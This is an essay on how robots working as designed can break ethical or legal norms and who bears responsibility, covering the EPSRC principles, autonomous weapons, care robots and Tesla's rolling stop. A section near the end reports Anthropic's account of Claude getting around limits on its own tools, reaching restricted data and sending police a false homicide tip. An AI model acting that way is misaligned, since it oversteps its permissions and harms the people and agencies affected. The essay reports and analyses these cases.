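# When a robot's designed function conflicts with ethical rules, and who is responsible

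## Robots, their functions and the codes written for them

A robot can do what its makers built it to do and still break a moral or legal rule written for robots. Deciding whether the function or the rule should take priority is partly an engineering problem. Who is responsible for the outcome is a question for both ethics and law, and the person who is morally responsible is not always the one who is legally responsible.

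A care robot's designed function can conflict with ethical rules. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that gathers information about a vulnerable person day and night and sends it to a hospital. This constant watching has a medical purpose and is presumably why anyone would buy the robot. Yet the paper also says that people should design and operate robots in keeping with the law and fundamental rights, and privacy is the one right it singles out. It adds that patients have a right to control their own lives, for instance by refusing treatment. The conflict exists even though the robot has no fault, because the more closely it watches, the better it does its job and the more it intrudes.

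Watching the patient is the robot's *designed function*, meaning what its makers specified and built it to do, including the trade-offs they chose. If the firm chose continuous video over a simple fall alarm because doctors wanted the detail, a robot that films the patient undressing is working as designed, even if nobody at the firm wanted that particular film. The privacy rule is a *codified norm*, meaning a moral or legal rule written into a code, standard, law or specification. A *norm conflict* occurs when a robot cannot do its task without breaking a norm, or cannot keep one norm without breaking another.

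A robot's *designer* is the people and firms that specify, build, train and release it. Its *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys, supervises or commands it. The care robot's operator might be a hospital, or a daughter who set it up in her father's flat. The designer or the operator might bear *moral responsibility* for what happens, which means being a fitting target of blame or praise, or being the one who must answer for it. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it. A court may hold a firm liable even if nobody there behaved badly, and people can deserve blame for things the law doesn't cover.

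### Rules for the robot and rules for its owners

The best-known code for robots is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he published in a 1942 short story, "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Asimov ranked the laws and placed every duty in them on the robot, and none on the people who build it or give it orders.

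The order of the laws cannot settle the care robot's conflict. Watching the patient prevents harm, but a loss of privacy is arguably a harm too, so both sides fall under the First Law. If the designer counts only physical injury as harm, the laws do settle the conflict, but the result is rather worse. A patient's order to look away falls under the Second Law, so the robot must ignore it whenever obeying might let the patient be injured.

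Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University wrote a set of three laws in 2009, which comes directly after Asimov's in the chronological list in Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019). Their first law forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machine meets "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics". The second requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. The third requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can also hand over control smoothly.

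Only the first of Murphy and Woods's three laws has a human as its grammatical subject. The other two begin "A robot must", as Asimov's do, but they require capabilities that somebody has to build in, so in practice they bind the designer. Murphy and Woods's main objection to Asimov was that his First Law makes the robot responsible for safety, whereas after an accident people look for whoever set the machine up wrongly or failed to stop it. Under their laws, the hospital is responsible for the care robot's privacy problem before anyone switches the robot on.

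### The EPSRC principles

In September 2010 two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the funders had required no document from the meeting. The academics wanted something to show for their time. Officials, for their part, worried that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The group drafted five principles, and the EPSRC put them online in 2011. Each has a semi-legal wording and a looser one for the general reader. In outline:

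1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design one solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. People should design and operate robots to comply, "as far as is practicable", with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
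4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not exploit vulnerable users by deceiving them, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who has legal responsibility for any robot.

Boden and colleagues did not build on Asimov's laws, mainly because the laws treat robots as if they were people, when the humans who design and use robots "must be the actual subjects of any law". They add that the laws are devices for telling stories, and that the stories are full of loopholes. The laws would also fail in practice, because a robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm, and cannot understand and obey every order when people themselves get confused about what instructions mean.

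The practical reasons depend on what machines can do, so they weaken as machines improve. The last reason would still apply to a robot that understood every order perfectly, because people would still have made it, sold it and put it to work.

Rules written for the machine have come back anyway. The last clause of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2017 ethical guidelines, reproduced by Robohub, requires AI itself to follow them in the same way as the society's members. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by researchers from Princeton University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts law-like principles in plain language as a serious strategy for controlling AI and compares them to Asimov's. It also warns that even humans struggle to interpret such rules consistently, which is close to the EPSRC group's worry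 about orders. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to robots. A learned model predicts how the robot's next action would affect its surroundings, software applies legal rules to those predictions, and the result limits what the robot may plan. People can add rules while the system is running.

This contradicts the EPSRC group less directly than it might seem to. A designer can put a norm into a robot's software without making the robot answerable for breaking it, and Boden and colleagues want people to design robots whose actions obey human laws. But they reject treating the machine as the party that owes the duty. The Japanese clause does seem to treat the AI that way, since it makes compliance a condition of the AI's becoming "a member or a quasi-member of society".

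The EPSRC group's most useful remark about norm conflicts is in its commentary on the second principle. The group writes that hardly anyone sets out to build a robot that breaks the law, but designers are not lawyers and need reminding that building a robot to do its task as well as possible must sometimes be balanced against protective laws and human rights standards. The group thus admits that the best-performing robot may be the wrong one to build. Its example is the round-the-clock care robot, for which it suggests keeping data only for a limited time and considering an off-switch. Both safeguards make the robot less useful, since it will miss a fall while it is off, and a doctor who wants last year's readings will not find them. The group does not say how much function a designer should give up for how much privacy, and the word "balanced" leaves open whether privacy is a limit on the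 design or one consideration to weigh against others.

The group holds that if a robot breaks the law, one or more humans are always legally and morally responsible, though not necessarily the designer. Designers may have to think ahead because some robots learn, but users can make a robot do things its designers never foresaw. An owner may also have to supervise the user, as when a parent buys a robot for a child. If design faults and a user's modifications together cause a malfunction, the designer and user might share liability. The group raised the idea of a register of robots, like Britain's register of cars, so that an injured person would know where to start looking for whoever is responsible.

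### Objections to the principles, and a defence

In April 2016 the AISB, a British society for AI research, held a workshop to reassess the principles, and most of the published criticism comes from it. Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, agrees with their general direction but objects that they don't separate legal duties from ethical demands. The two are logically independent, since a legal act can be unethical and an ethical act illegal. Mixing them may lead a designer to read a principle as optional advice when the law already requires it and punishes violations. And because the principles mostly restate existing law, they leave out further ethical demands that would be well suited to a voluntary code. Müller wants the drafters to state what the law requires, of whom and in which country, and then list separately what ethics adds.

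The second principle puts laws, rights and freedoms into one sentence and applies "as far as is practicable" to all of them. Müller points out that nobody can normally plead that they obeyed the law only as far as was practicable. The version for general readers drops the phrase, so the two wordings differ slightly in what they require. Müller's complaint matters for the care robot because a designer deciding how much it should record needs to know which parts of "privacy" are legal limits and which are matters of decency left partly to the designer's discretion.

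Bryson, one of the original drafters, wrote a defence of the principles for the same workshop, so it does not answer Müller point by point. Bryson treats the principles as policy, meaning guidelines that a substantial, "if perhaps arbitrary", part of the affected community agreed on and a public body published. Bryson reads the first three as corrections of Asimov's laws. Robots are not responsible parties and so cannot kill, but people can use them to kill, so the first principle covers that use. Obedience implies moral agency, so the second principle replaces it with conformity to ordinary laws and standards. Robots have no selves to protect, so the third principle protects people from badly made robots. The principles were meant to make clear that responsibility for a robot works as it does for any other manufactured object, and to stop firms from escaping liability by claiming that robots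 are special.

If that was the purpose, the text was meant to restate existing law, and this half of Müller's complaint loses much of its force. The other half still holds, because a designer cannot tell from the text which demands are binding. In Bryson's comparison, a robot's manufacturer should have exactly as much responsibility for the machinery "working to specification" as the maker of a car or a power tool. That fits a robot that falls short of its specification better than it fits the care robot, which fully meets its specification.

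Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, illustrates this weakness with an imagined hospital robot that helps patients to drink. It never spills, never scalds anyone and never gives too much. But better-hydrated patients wet their beds more often, so staff fit catheters, and some patients become incontinent and rarely recover. Others fall on the way to the toilet. Boddington draws on clinical literature about incontinence and falls, and argues that such side effects are worst when the robot is especially good at its task. She proposes separating the ethics of design from the ethics of use, testing robots where they will actually work, and having designers and users agree on who looks out for what. She also draws out an unstated consequence of the second principle, which is that if robots cannot be responsible, then each time one replaces a nurse or an assistant, that person's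 responsibilities pass to somebody else or get lost.

Other critics disputed the drafters' view of what a robot is. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, accepts that most present robots are little more than tools, but objects to the change from "multi-use tools" in the first principle to "just tools" in the commentary on the second. Prescott argues that future robots might have real psychological capacities, and that people may treat a robot as a companion even if it clearly looks like a machine. Prescott is a director of a company that develops companion robots. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, thinks the drafters began with an inadequate idea of the human. Neither objection shifts responsibility away from the people around the robots that Prescott accepts are tools.

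The workshop participants voted on fourteen proposed changes. Prescott and Szollosy (2017) report in *Ethical principles of robotics* that nine passed, although their breakdown shows majorities for only seven. The participants agreed unanimously that the principles should be amended through "a thorough and inclusive process".

### From principles to a British standard

The principles gained more official status a few weeks after the workshop, at the end of April 2016, when the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, incorporated them into its newly published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and application of robots. In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, Alan Winfield, who like Bryson helped to draft the EPSRC principles, calls BS 8611 almost certainly the world's first explicit ethical standard in robotics. Robohub's *What's new in robotics this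 week* quotes lines from the standard's opening, including the statement that "humans, not robots, are the responsible agents".

BS 8611 is guidance, not a code of practice. It sets out how designers can assess and reduce a robot's ethical risks. Winfield counts twenty distinct hazards in the first edition, including deception, loss of employment and infringement of privacy. Under the standard, the care robot's privacy problem is therefore a risk for its designer to assess.

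BSI withdrew that first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), on 27 March 2023 and published the current one, *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), the same day as BS 8611:2023. New kinds of robot had brought new ethical hazards, and the revision mainly updated the parts of the guide that help users identify them. BSI (2023) names designers, managers, operators and systems integrators among its intended readers.

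## How a robot that works as designed comes to break a norm

A robot malfunctions when it departs from what its designer specified, as when a care robot keeps filming after a nurse switches off its camera. Somebody should then repair it. But if the robot films a patient undressing while the camera is meant to be on, it is working as designed and there is nothing to repair, so only a change to the specification would end the breach of privacy.

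An investigator can tell a fault from a design choice by comparing what the robot did with what its designer specified. This is easy when the specification gives the behaviour as a number, such as a maximum speed. It is harder when the robot learned the behaviour, because the designer specified a task and a training method and may never have described the behaviour. Accidents can also involve both, as the Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023 did.

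The EPSRC principles give more guidance on faulty robots than on working ones. In their commentary on legal responsibility, Boden and colleagues write that if a robot "malfunctions and causes damage, a human will be to blame", and their example of shared fault is also a malfunction. When the robot worked as designed, there is no malfunction to trace, so the injured person has to look for a choice that somebody made. That choice may concern what the robot is for, how it does its job, how its makers tuned it, which norms they gave it, or how much freedom they left it in carrying out a task.

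### Weapons and the national-security exception

A weapon is designed to harm people, so its intended function violates a norm against harming people. The first EPSRC principle forbids designing robots "solely or primarily" to kill or harm humans, except for national security. Boden and colleagues compare robots to guns and knives, which most societies control but do not ban. They acknowledge that the principle limits what firms can sell, but consider it essential if people are to accept robots as safe in civil society. They were evidently more concerned with the civilian market than with military use.

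The words "solely or primarily" still permit many designs that can harm people. A warehouse robot that patrols at night and gives intruders an electric shock is primarily a guard, so the wording would allow it. The drafters dealt with that case separately by deleting a phrase that would have let manufacturers or owners build in "self defence". They concluded that nobody should arm a robot to protect itself. They noted that this goes further than existing law, under which a court would ask whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault without reasonable excuse.

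International law already contains a stricter test of purpose. A 1995 protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of several combat functions. It does not ban lasers that blind someone by accident in otherwise lawful use. States can therefore prohibit a designed function without making an exception for national security.

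Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wants to prohibit robots that choose whom to kill. In *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, Sharkey (2017) argues against the first EPSRC principle on ethical, legal and other grounds, and concentrates on security and armed conflict, which the principle exempts. The exemption covers both drones whose pilots pick each target and machines that pick their own, but the objection in Sharkey's title is only to the second.

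In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey called for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting by free-ranging robots, for three main reasons. First, the law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and Sharkey doubted that a machine could. Second, the law requires attackers to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military advantage of an attack, which takes judgement about the particular situation. Third, somebody must be accountable for an unlawful killing, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that holding anyone accountable might be impossible when a weapon chooses its own targets.

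Sharkey's doubt about distinguishing combatants is partly about technology, so better sensors and software weaken it. They don't remove it, because a person's legal status can depend on what that person is doing. A soldier who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian who picks up a rifle and fires may become one. The point about accountability would hold even if the machine's sensors were perfect.

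Supporters of the exception can appeal to military necessity. A country under attack may need a weapon that reacts faster than a person, or one that keeps working after an enemy jams its radio link. This is a serious reason for a voluntary code to exempt defence, but a weaker one for breaking a treaty, because the law of war allows necessary force only where its rules do not otherwise forbid it. In the Hostages case of 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg rejected the argument that necessity justifies violating those rules. Necessity therefore matters most while states are still deciding whether to write a rule.

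According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia contended at the UN talks that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Most governments taking part replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

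The talks take place under the CCW, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. According to a United Nations transcript, its group of government experts adopted by consensus the report on the group's three years of work on 4 September 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the November review conference in Geneva open negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

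*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also opposed binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

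Negotiators announced a compromise on 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an "instrument", and states will then decide whether it is binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General, however, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026.

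No treaty currently forbids robots designed specifically to find and kill people without a human choosing the target, but the general law of war still governs each attack. An autonomous weapon that follows its specification may break no codified norm when it kills a combatant, but it breaks one if it kills a farmer.

### Care robots and companions

Nobody objects to the care robot's purpose. A hospital may monitor a frail patient's health, and a daughter may want to know if her father has fallen. The privacy problem comes from how the robot monitors people, and its designer had several options. An alarm button records almost nothing, and a depth sensor can detect a body on the floor without capturing a recognisable face. Continuous video records everything in view, including visitors.

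Whether this is a true norm conflict depends on how well the less intrusive method works. Suppose video detects 98 of every 100 falls and a depth sensor detects 97. The designer can then respect privacy with almost no loss of function, and choosing video looks careless. If the sensor detects only 80, giving up video means missing 18 more falls in every hundred, and someone has to decide whether the patient's privacy is worth that. The patient is the obvious person to ask, because their right to control their own life is also at stake.

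Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes a similar comparison by limiting personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. If a depth sensor would do the job, a hospital will struggle to show that it needs video. But the duty falls on whoever decides why and how to process the data, which will usually be the hospital. The regulation only encourages manufacturers to take data protection into account when they develop products, so the hospital can be in breach because of a camera that the designer chose. The daughter may have no duty under the GDPR, which exempts purely household activities, but a firm or hospital that receives her father's data for its own purposes would not be exempt.

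Companion robots raise a different difficulty, because the behavior that may break a norm is most of what the customer pays for. Paro, a robotic seal that some care homes use with people who have dementia, moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it. It comforts people partly because it seems to enjoy the attention, which may conflict with the fourth EPSRC principle, against deceiving vulnerable users.

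Boden and colleagues count companionship for people who cannot keep a pet among the great promises of robotics, and they allow a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, so they did not mean to ban Paro, the robotic seal. They worried that a manufacturer would go on to tell an attached owner that the robot has needs or desires, and that the owner or the family would pay to satisfy them. On this reading, the seal may purr but may not whimper until someone buys it a new accessory.

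Their safeguard is a guarantee that owners and other people who deal with a robot can learn its true nature. They called this a way to "lift the curtain", after *The Wizard of Oz*, and suggested visible bar codes or a register of each robot's functions. They admitted that this was the hardest of the five rules to express. A register helps a parent who is buying a toy, but it does little for a person with dementia, who might read and understand the entry and forget it by the afternoon. The people most open to exploitation are often the least able to use the safeguard, and a robot that kept reminding them what it is would be a worse companion.

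Recent laws on companion software mostly rely on reminders. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires the firm behind an AI companion to tell users they are not communicating with a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice where a reasonable person might otherwise mistake the software for a human. If the firm knows the user is a minor, it must also give a reminder every three hours.

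California defines a companion by its natural-language interface and its capacity to meet a user's social needs, so the law probably covers a robot that chats and remembers its owner. It would not cover Paro, which doesn't talk. Neither state forbids a machine from saying it is lonely if the firm makes the required disclosures, and a lonely customer who knows the robot is a machine can still spend too much on it.

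The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the EPSRC group's worry. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation to distort someone's behaviour, if significant harm is likely. A few unfair charges might not count as significant harm. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would forbid firms to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a design goal. Under such a rule, a companion robot that worked as designed could break the law.

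### Driving software that breaks traffic law on purpose

In October 2020 Tesla gave some customers a test version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, with a feature the company called a "rolling stop". The feature let the car travel at up to 5.6 miles (9 kilometres) an hour through junctions with stop signs on every approach, where American traffic law requires a full stop.

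Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, lists the conditions under which the feature worked. The car had to be approaching below the speed threshold, have enough visibility, and detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. Engineers had worked out when they thought the car could safely ignore the sign and had written those conditions into the software, so ignoring it was not a malfunction.

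After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the feature through a software update. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that there had been no safety issue, because the car simply slowed to about two miles an hour and continued if the view was clear and nobody was there.

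Musk's defence has some force. Many human drivers do the same thing, and a cautious roll through an empty junction probably hurts nobody most of the time. But his defence addresses only the danger, and the law requires drivers to stop even when they see no one. That rule also protects the cyclist whom the driver or the camera has missed, while each of Tesla's conditions about other road users depended on the car having detected them. Tesla's engineers also made the decision for every car with the feature switched on, rather than for one car at one junction as a human driver does.

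A designer can have a better reason for making a robot break a traffic rule. In 2014 Google said that it had programmed its self-driving cars to exceed the speed limit by up to 10 miles an hour when surrounding traffic was faster, because driving more slowly than everyone else could be dangerous. The cars would break the limit for the sake of safety, which is also what the limit is for. Still, a private firm was deciding how far its cars could depart from a public rule. In 2018 the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland instead asked the public whether automated vehicles should ever be able to exceed a speed limit or mount the pavement. Boddington notes that robots may in some contexts need closer attention to local regulations. Traffic law is an example, since a setting that is lawful in one place may be an offence across the border.

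Tesla issued another recall in February 2023, covering 362,758 vehicles with the same software. NHTSA again described cars entering junctions with stop signs without stopping completely, along with cars responding too little to changes in the speed limit. Unlike the earlier notice, this one did not describe a feature with its own list of conditions, so it is harder to tell how much of the behavior was a design choice and how much was an error.

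In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars running red lights. Running a red light looks like a fault, because a designer would have no obvious reason to want it. That same month Tesla released a driving profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its other profiles, and drivers soon posted videos of cars traveling well above the speed limit. Tesla chose to offer a fast profile, and a customer who selects it also makes a choice. NHTSA said it was seeking information from Tesla, and that the human behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

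### When the norms pull in different directions

Asimov's "Runaround", the story that introduced the Three Laws, is about a robot that cannot satisfy the norms its designers gave it. Two men on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan casually orders a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool, but a danger near the pool could destroy the robot. Because Speedy is expensive, its makers have strengthened its Third Law, which requires it to protect itself. Hours later the men find it running in circles around the pool and babbling lines from Gilbert and Sullivan.

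As Asimov's laws are worded, there should be no problem. The Second Law outranks the Third, so Speedy should fetch the selenium and take the risk. But the robot's makers built the laws as competing pressures, and a simple model shows how it gets stuck. Let $k$ be the strength of the order, $s$ the strength of the robot's self-protection, and $d(r)$ the danger at distance $r$ from the pool, which grows as the robot gets closer. Speedy advances as long as $k > s \cdot d(r)$ and stops at the distance $r^*$ where

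$$k = s \cdot d(r^*)$$

With a firm order, $k$ is larger than $s \cdot d(0)$, the pressure at the pool, and the robot goes all the way there. Donovan's casual order makes $k$ small and the manufacturer has made $s$ large, so the two pressures balance some distance from the pool, and Speedy can neither obey nor leave. The men use chemicals to increase the danger and try to drive Speedy home, but it settles into a wider circle, as the equation predicts.

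Powell finally risks his life by walking out into the sun. The First Law overrides the other two pressures, and Speedy rescues him. The men then send Speedy to a different pool with a much stronger order, and it returns with the selenium. No part of the robot ever failed. It had been endangering the men by not coming back, but nobody had told it that their lives depended on the errand.

A designer who sees such a clash coming may rewrite one of the norms. In a later Asimov story, "Little Lost Robot", people at a base work for short periods in low levels of radiation that are safe for them but ruin a robot's brain. The robots keep rushing in to save them and destroy themselves. The manufacturer therefore supplies some robots without the clause that forbids them to let a human come to harm through inaction. These robots stop interfering, but the change leaves a new gap, because such a robot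 could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing that it can catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

Real ethical codes also contain such clashes, though less dramatic ones. Boden and colleagues want a robot's machine nature to be transparent and robots to be secure against attack. They all supported open-source software in general but worried about what inexperienced hackers might do with code that controls a physical machine. Publishing the code helps owners learn what a robot really does, but it may also help attackers take it over. They asked for help in thinking about the problem.

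### A task pursued past a restriction

In the last kind of conflict, a machine breaks a restriction to complete its task. The best recent evidence comes from software agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's AI model, Claude, acted on real websites and outside systems in ways nobody had intended. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching restricted data, and getting around limits on one of Claude's own tools.

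Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Outsiders can't easily check this because the company withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

On 18 July, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the message began "I may have information regarding this case" and described a sighting. The name and contact fields were blank. CBS News' *Philadelphia police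 say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. The police pointed out that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

It is debatable whether any of this counts as working as designed. Anthropic calls the actions unintended, and a model that got past an explicit limit plainly departed from part of what its designer wanted, but no component broke. Anthropic wants a model that finishes what it starts, and one that stopped at every obstacle would be little use. The same persistence becomes a breach when the obstacle is a rule and not just a difficulty. The police tip is closer still to a design conflict, because a model instructed to make up tasks on random pages and carry them out will eventually reach a form that nobody should fill in for practice.

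A designer might train a hospital delivery robot to reach every ward quickly, and the robot might learn to follow nurses through a door that it has no permission to open. Its delivery times would be excellent and it would never break the lock, but it would still be bypassing the access restriction.

### Who could have prevented the breach

With weapons, the most important decision is made before anyone builds the robot. A careful commander can choose where to use an autonomous weapon and when to withdraw it, but cannot make it anything other than a weapon. Those who commission the machine or agree to build it can prevent a forbidden purpose, as can the states that decide whether to forbid it. Under the CCW's consensus rule, one unwilling state can keep a new prohibition out of that treaty.

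The designer of a care or companion robot has the most options, and the operator has fewer once the product exists. A hospital buying a thousand robots can insist on depth sensors, but the daughter can only choose whether to buy the robot and whether to turn it off when she visits. The designer, however, has never seen her father's flat and does not know that the robot will stand facing the bathroom. Boddington's proposal to separate questions about design from questions about use fits this case well, because the designer and the operator each know something the other needs.

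Tesla could end the rolling stop in every affected car with one update, which is good evidence that it could have prevented the breach by never shipping the feature. The driver could also brake. But a car at 5.6 miles an hour covers about two and a half metres a second, so a driver who expects it to stop, and notices only at the line that it hasn't, will be in the junction by the time they react. NHTSA secured the recall fifteen months after the feature appeared.

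Speedy's case is harder, because each decision was sensible given what the person making it knew. The manufacturer had reason to protect an expensive robot. Donovan didn't know about the danger at the pool, so he had no reason to make a routine errand sound urgent. Either could have prevented the stall, but would have needed information that the other had or that neither had. The manufacturer was better able to look for that information in advance, by testing how the strengthened Third Law interacted with a weak order.

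In the Claude cases, Anthropic was both designer and operator. It trained the model, set it to work and gave it access to live websites, and it could have intervened at any of those points. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting live web access for internal evaluations. That works whatever the model has learned about restrictions, though the tests then reveal less about how it behaves on real websites. When a firm sells a robot to someone else, control is divided between them. The designer of a hospital robot, for example, influences how it treats a closed door, while the hospital decides which doors have locks that stop it from following a nurse through.

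## Limits and rules set before a robot is released

If a designer expects a delivery robot to follow nurses through restricted doors, they can address this before anyone buys the robot. The first chance is when someone decides what the robot is for and where it may work. Later, the design team can ask patients and staff what they would object to and write the answers as rules that software can check. If a language model runs the robot, the team can also give the model written instructions in ordinary English. All of these measures require someone to foresee the problem, but keeping the robot out of wards altogether takes much less foresight than listing every restricted door.

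### Restricting the function

In principle, new weapons already go through a check of this kind. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when a state studies or develops the weapon, so a review can end a project before production begins. This duty applies now, regardless of the outcome of the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

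The reviewers are usually military lawyers, advised by engineers and doctors. They start from the weapon's technical description, test results and planned use. They check whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, whether troops can direct it at military targets, and whether a treaty bans it outright, as the 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers. They then approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions. Conditions probably matter most for autonomous weapons. A machine that can't tell a farmer from a fighter may still be lawful for shooting down missiles over the open sea, and a review can limit it to that use.

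Enforcement is weak because each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol, although it reviews new weapons under its own policy. Under the official commentary on the protocol, states judge a weapon by the normal use they expect at the time of the review, so a weapon can pass and a commander can later use it in a crowded village.

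Learned software makes that expectation less reliable. A shell's blast radius, measured on a test range, will be much the same elsewhere, but a targeting program's error rate depends on what people wear and carry, how they move and how weather affects the sensors, all of which change from one war to the next. ICRC guidance recommends a new review when a state modifies a weapon. That covers a software update, since somebody decides to install it, but a weapon that keeps learning in the field could change without anyone deciding to change it.

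Civilian firms can use contracts to restrict where customers use their robots. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and hands the movements to other software. The model's published description, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids customers to use it for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transportation. The ban extends to other areas where safety protocols are "vital" and a malfunction could foreseeably hurt someone or damage property. A humanoid robot could foreseeably damage property almost anywhere, so the ban's scope depends largely on how "vital" is interpreted. The software would still run in a hospital ward, so this condition of use works only if customers obey it.

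Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose more specific permissions on behalf of their company, Wybe Labs, each covering one robot, one kind of task and one site. A robot might earn permission to deliver meals on its own in a care home but still need a live supervisor when helping a resident out of a chair. It could do clinical work only as an instrument under a health worker's continuous supervision. A good record in the care home would not count towards permission to work in a private flat.

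In one example, a meal-delivery robot senses its surroundings with thermal and depth sensors. The operator may use colour video only to diagnose a fault, for a limited time and with explicit authorisation. This makes privacy close to a *hard constraint*, a norm that no gain in task performance can outweigh.

To move from supervised work to conditional autonomy, the meal robot would need at least 400 supervised hours at the site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. That allows one intervention in 400 hours, which is a fairly weak test. If the robot needs no intervention in $n$ hours, the usual 95% upper bound on its true intervention rate is about $3/n$ per hour. Even with no interventions in 400 hours, that bound is 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Showing that the true rate is within the limit would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. The scheme is a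 proposal, not an adopted standard, and Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated their thresholds empirically.

The scheme handles change better than a one-off review. A robot that learns on site gets less autonomy than one whose software doesn't change. A near miss automatically suspends the permission, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it. But the scheme relies on people keeping the logs honestly, and those people would presumably work for the operator, who could lose the use of the robot.

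### Eliciting norms during design

Even if a robot is only allowed to deliver meals, the design team still has to find out which norms that job might break. For example, the robot may pass an open bathroom door, and the restriction doesn't determine what it should do then.

IEEE 7000, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2021, sets out a process for turning ethical values into technical requirements. The design team describes how and where people will use the system and identifies everyone it will affect, including people who never chose to use it. The team then considers the benefits and harms these people can expect, the effects on their character, and the duties at stake, which correspond roughly to utilitarian, virtue and duty ethics. It uses the answers to make a ranked list of values, derives ethical requirements from that list, and translates those into technical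 requirements that engineers can build and test.

With the care robot, a patient might say that she minds strangers seeing her undressed far more than she minds a record of where she walks. The ethical requirement could then be that nobody can ever obtain a picture of her undressed, and the technical requirement that the robot use a sensor that records no pictures. Because the process links each technical requirement to the value behind it, an engineer who later wants to add a camera can look up why the robot doesn't have one.

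The IEEE 7000 process doesn't fix how values are ranked, so two firms could follow it faithfully and put privacy and fall detection in opposite orders. In the firm that puts fall detection first, privacy may end up as a *weighted norm*, which a large enough gain in task performance can outweigh. The ranking also depends a lot on whom the firm consults. The robot will film people with dementia, but they are harder to bring to a meeting than doctors and relatives.

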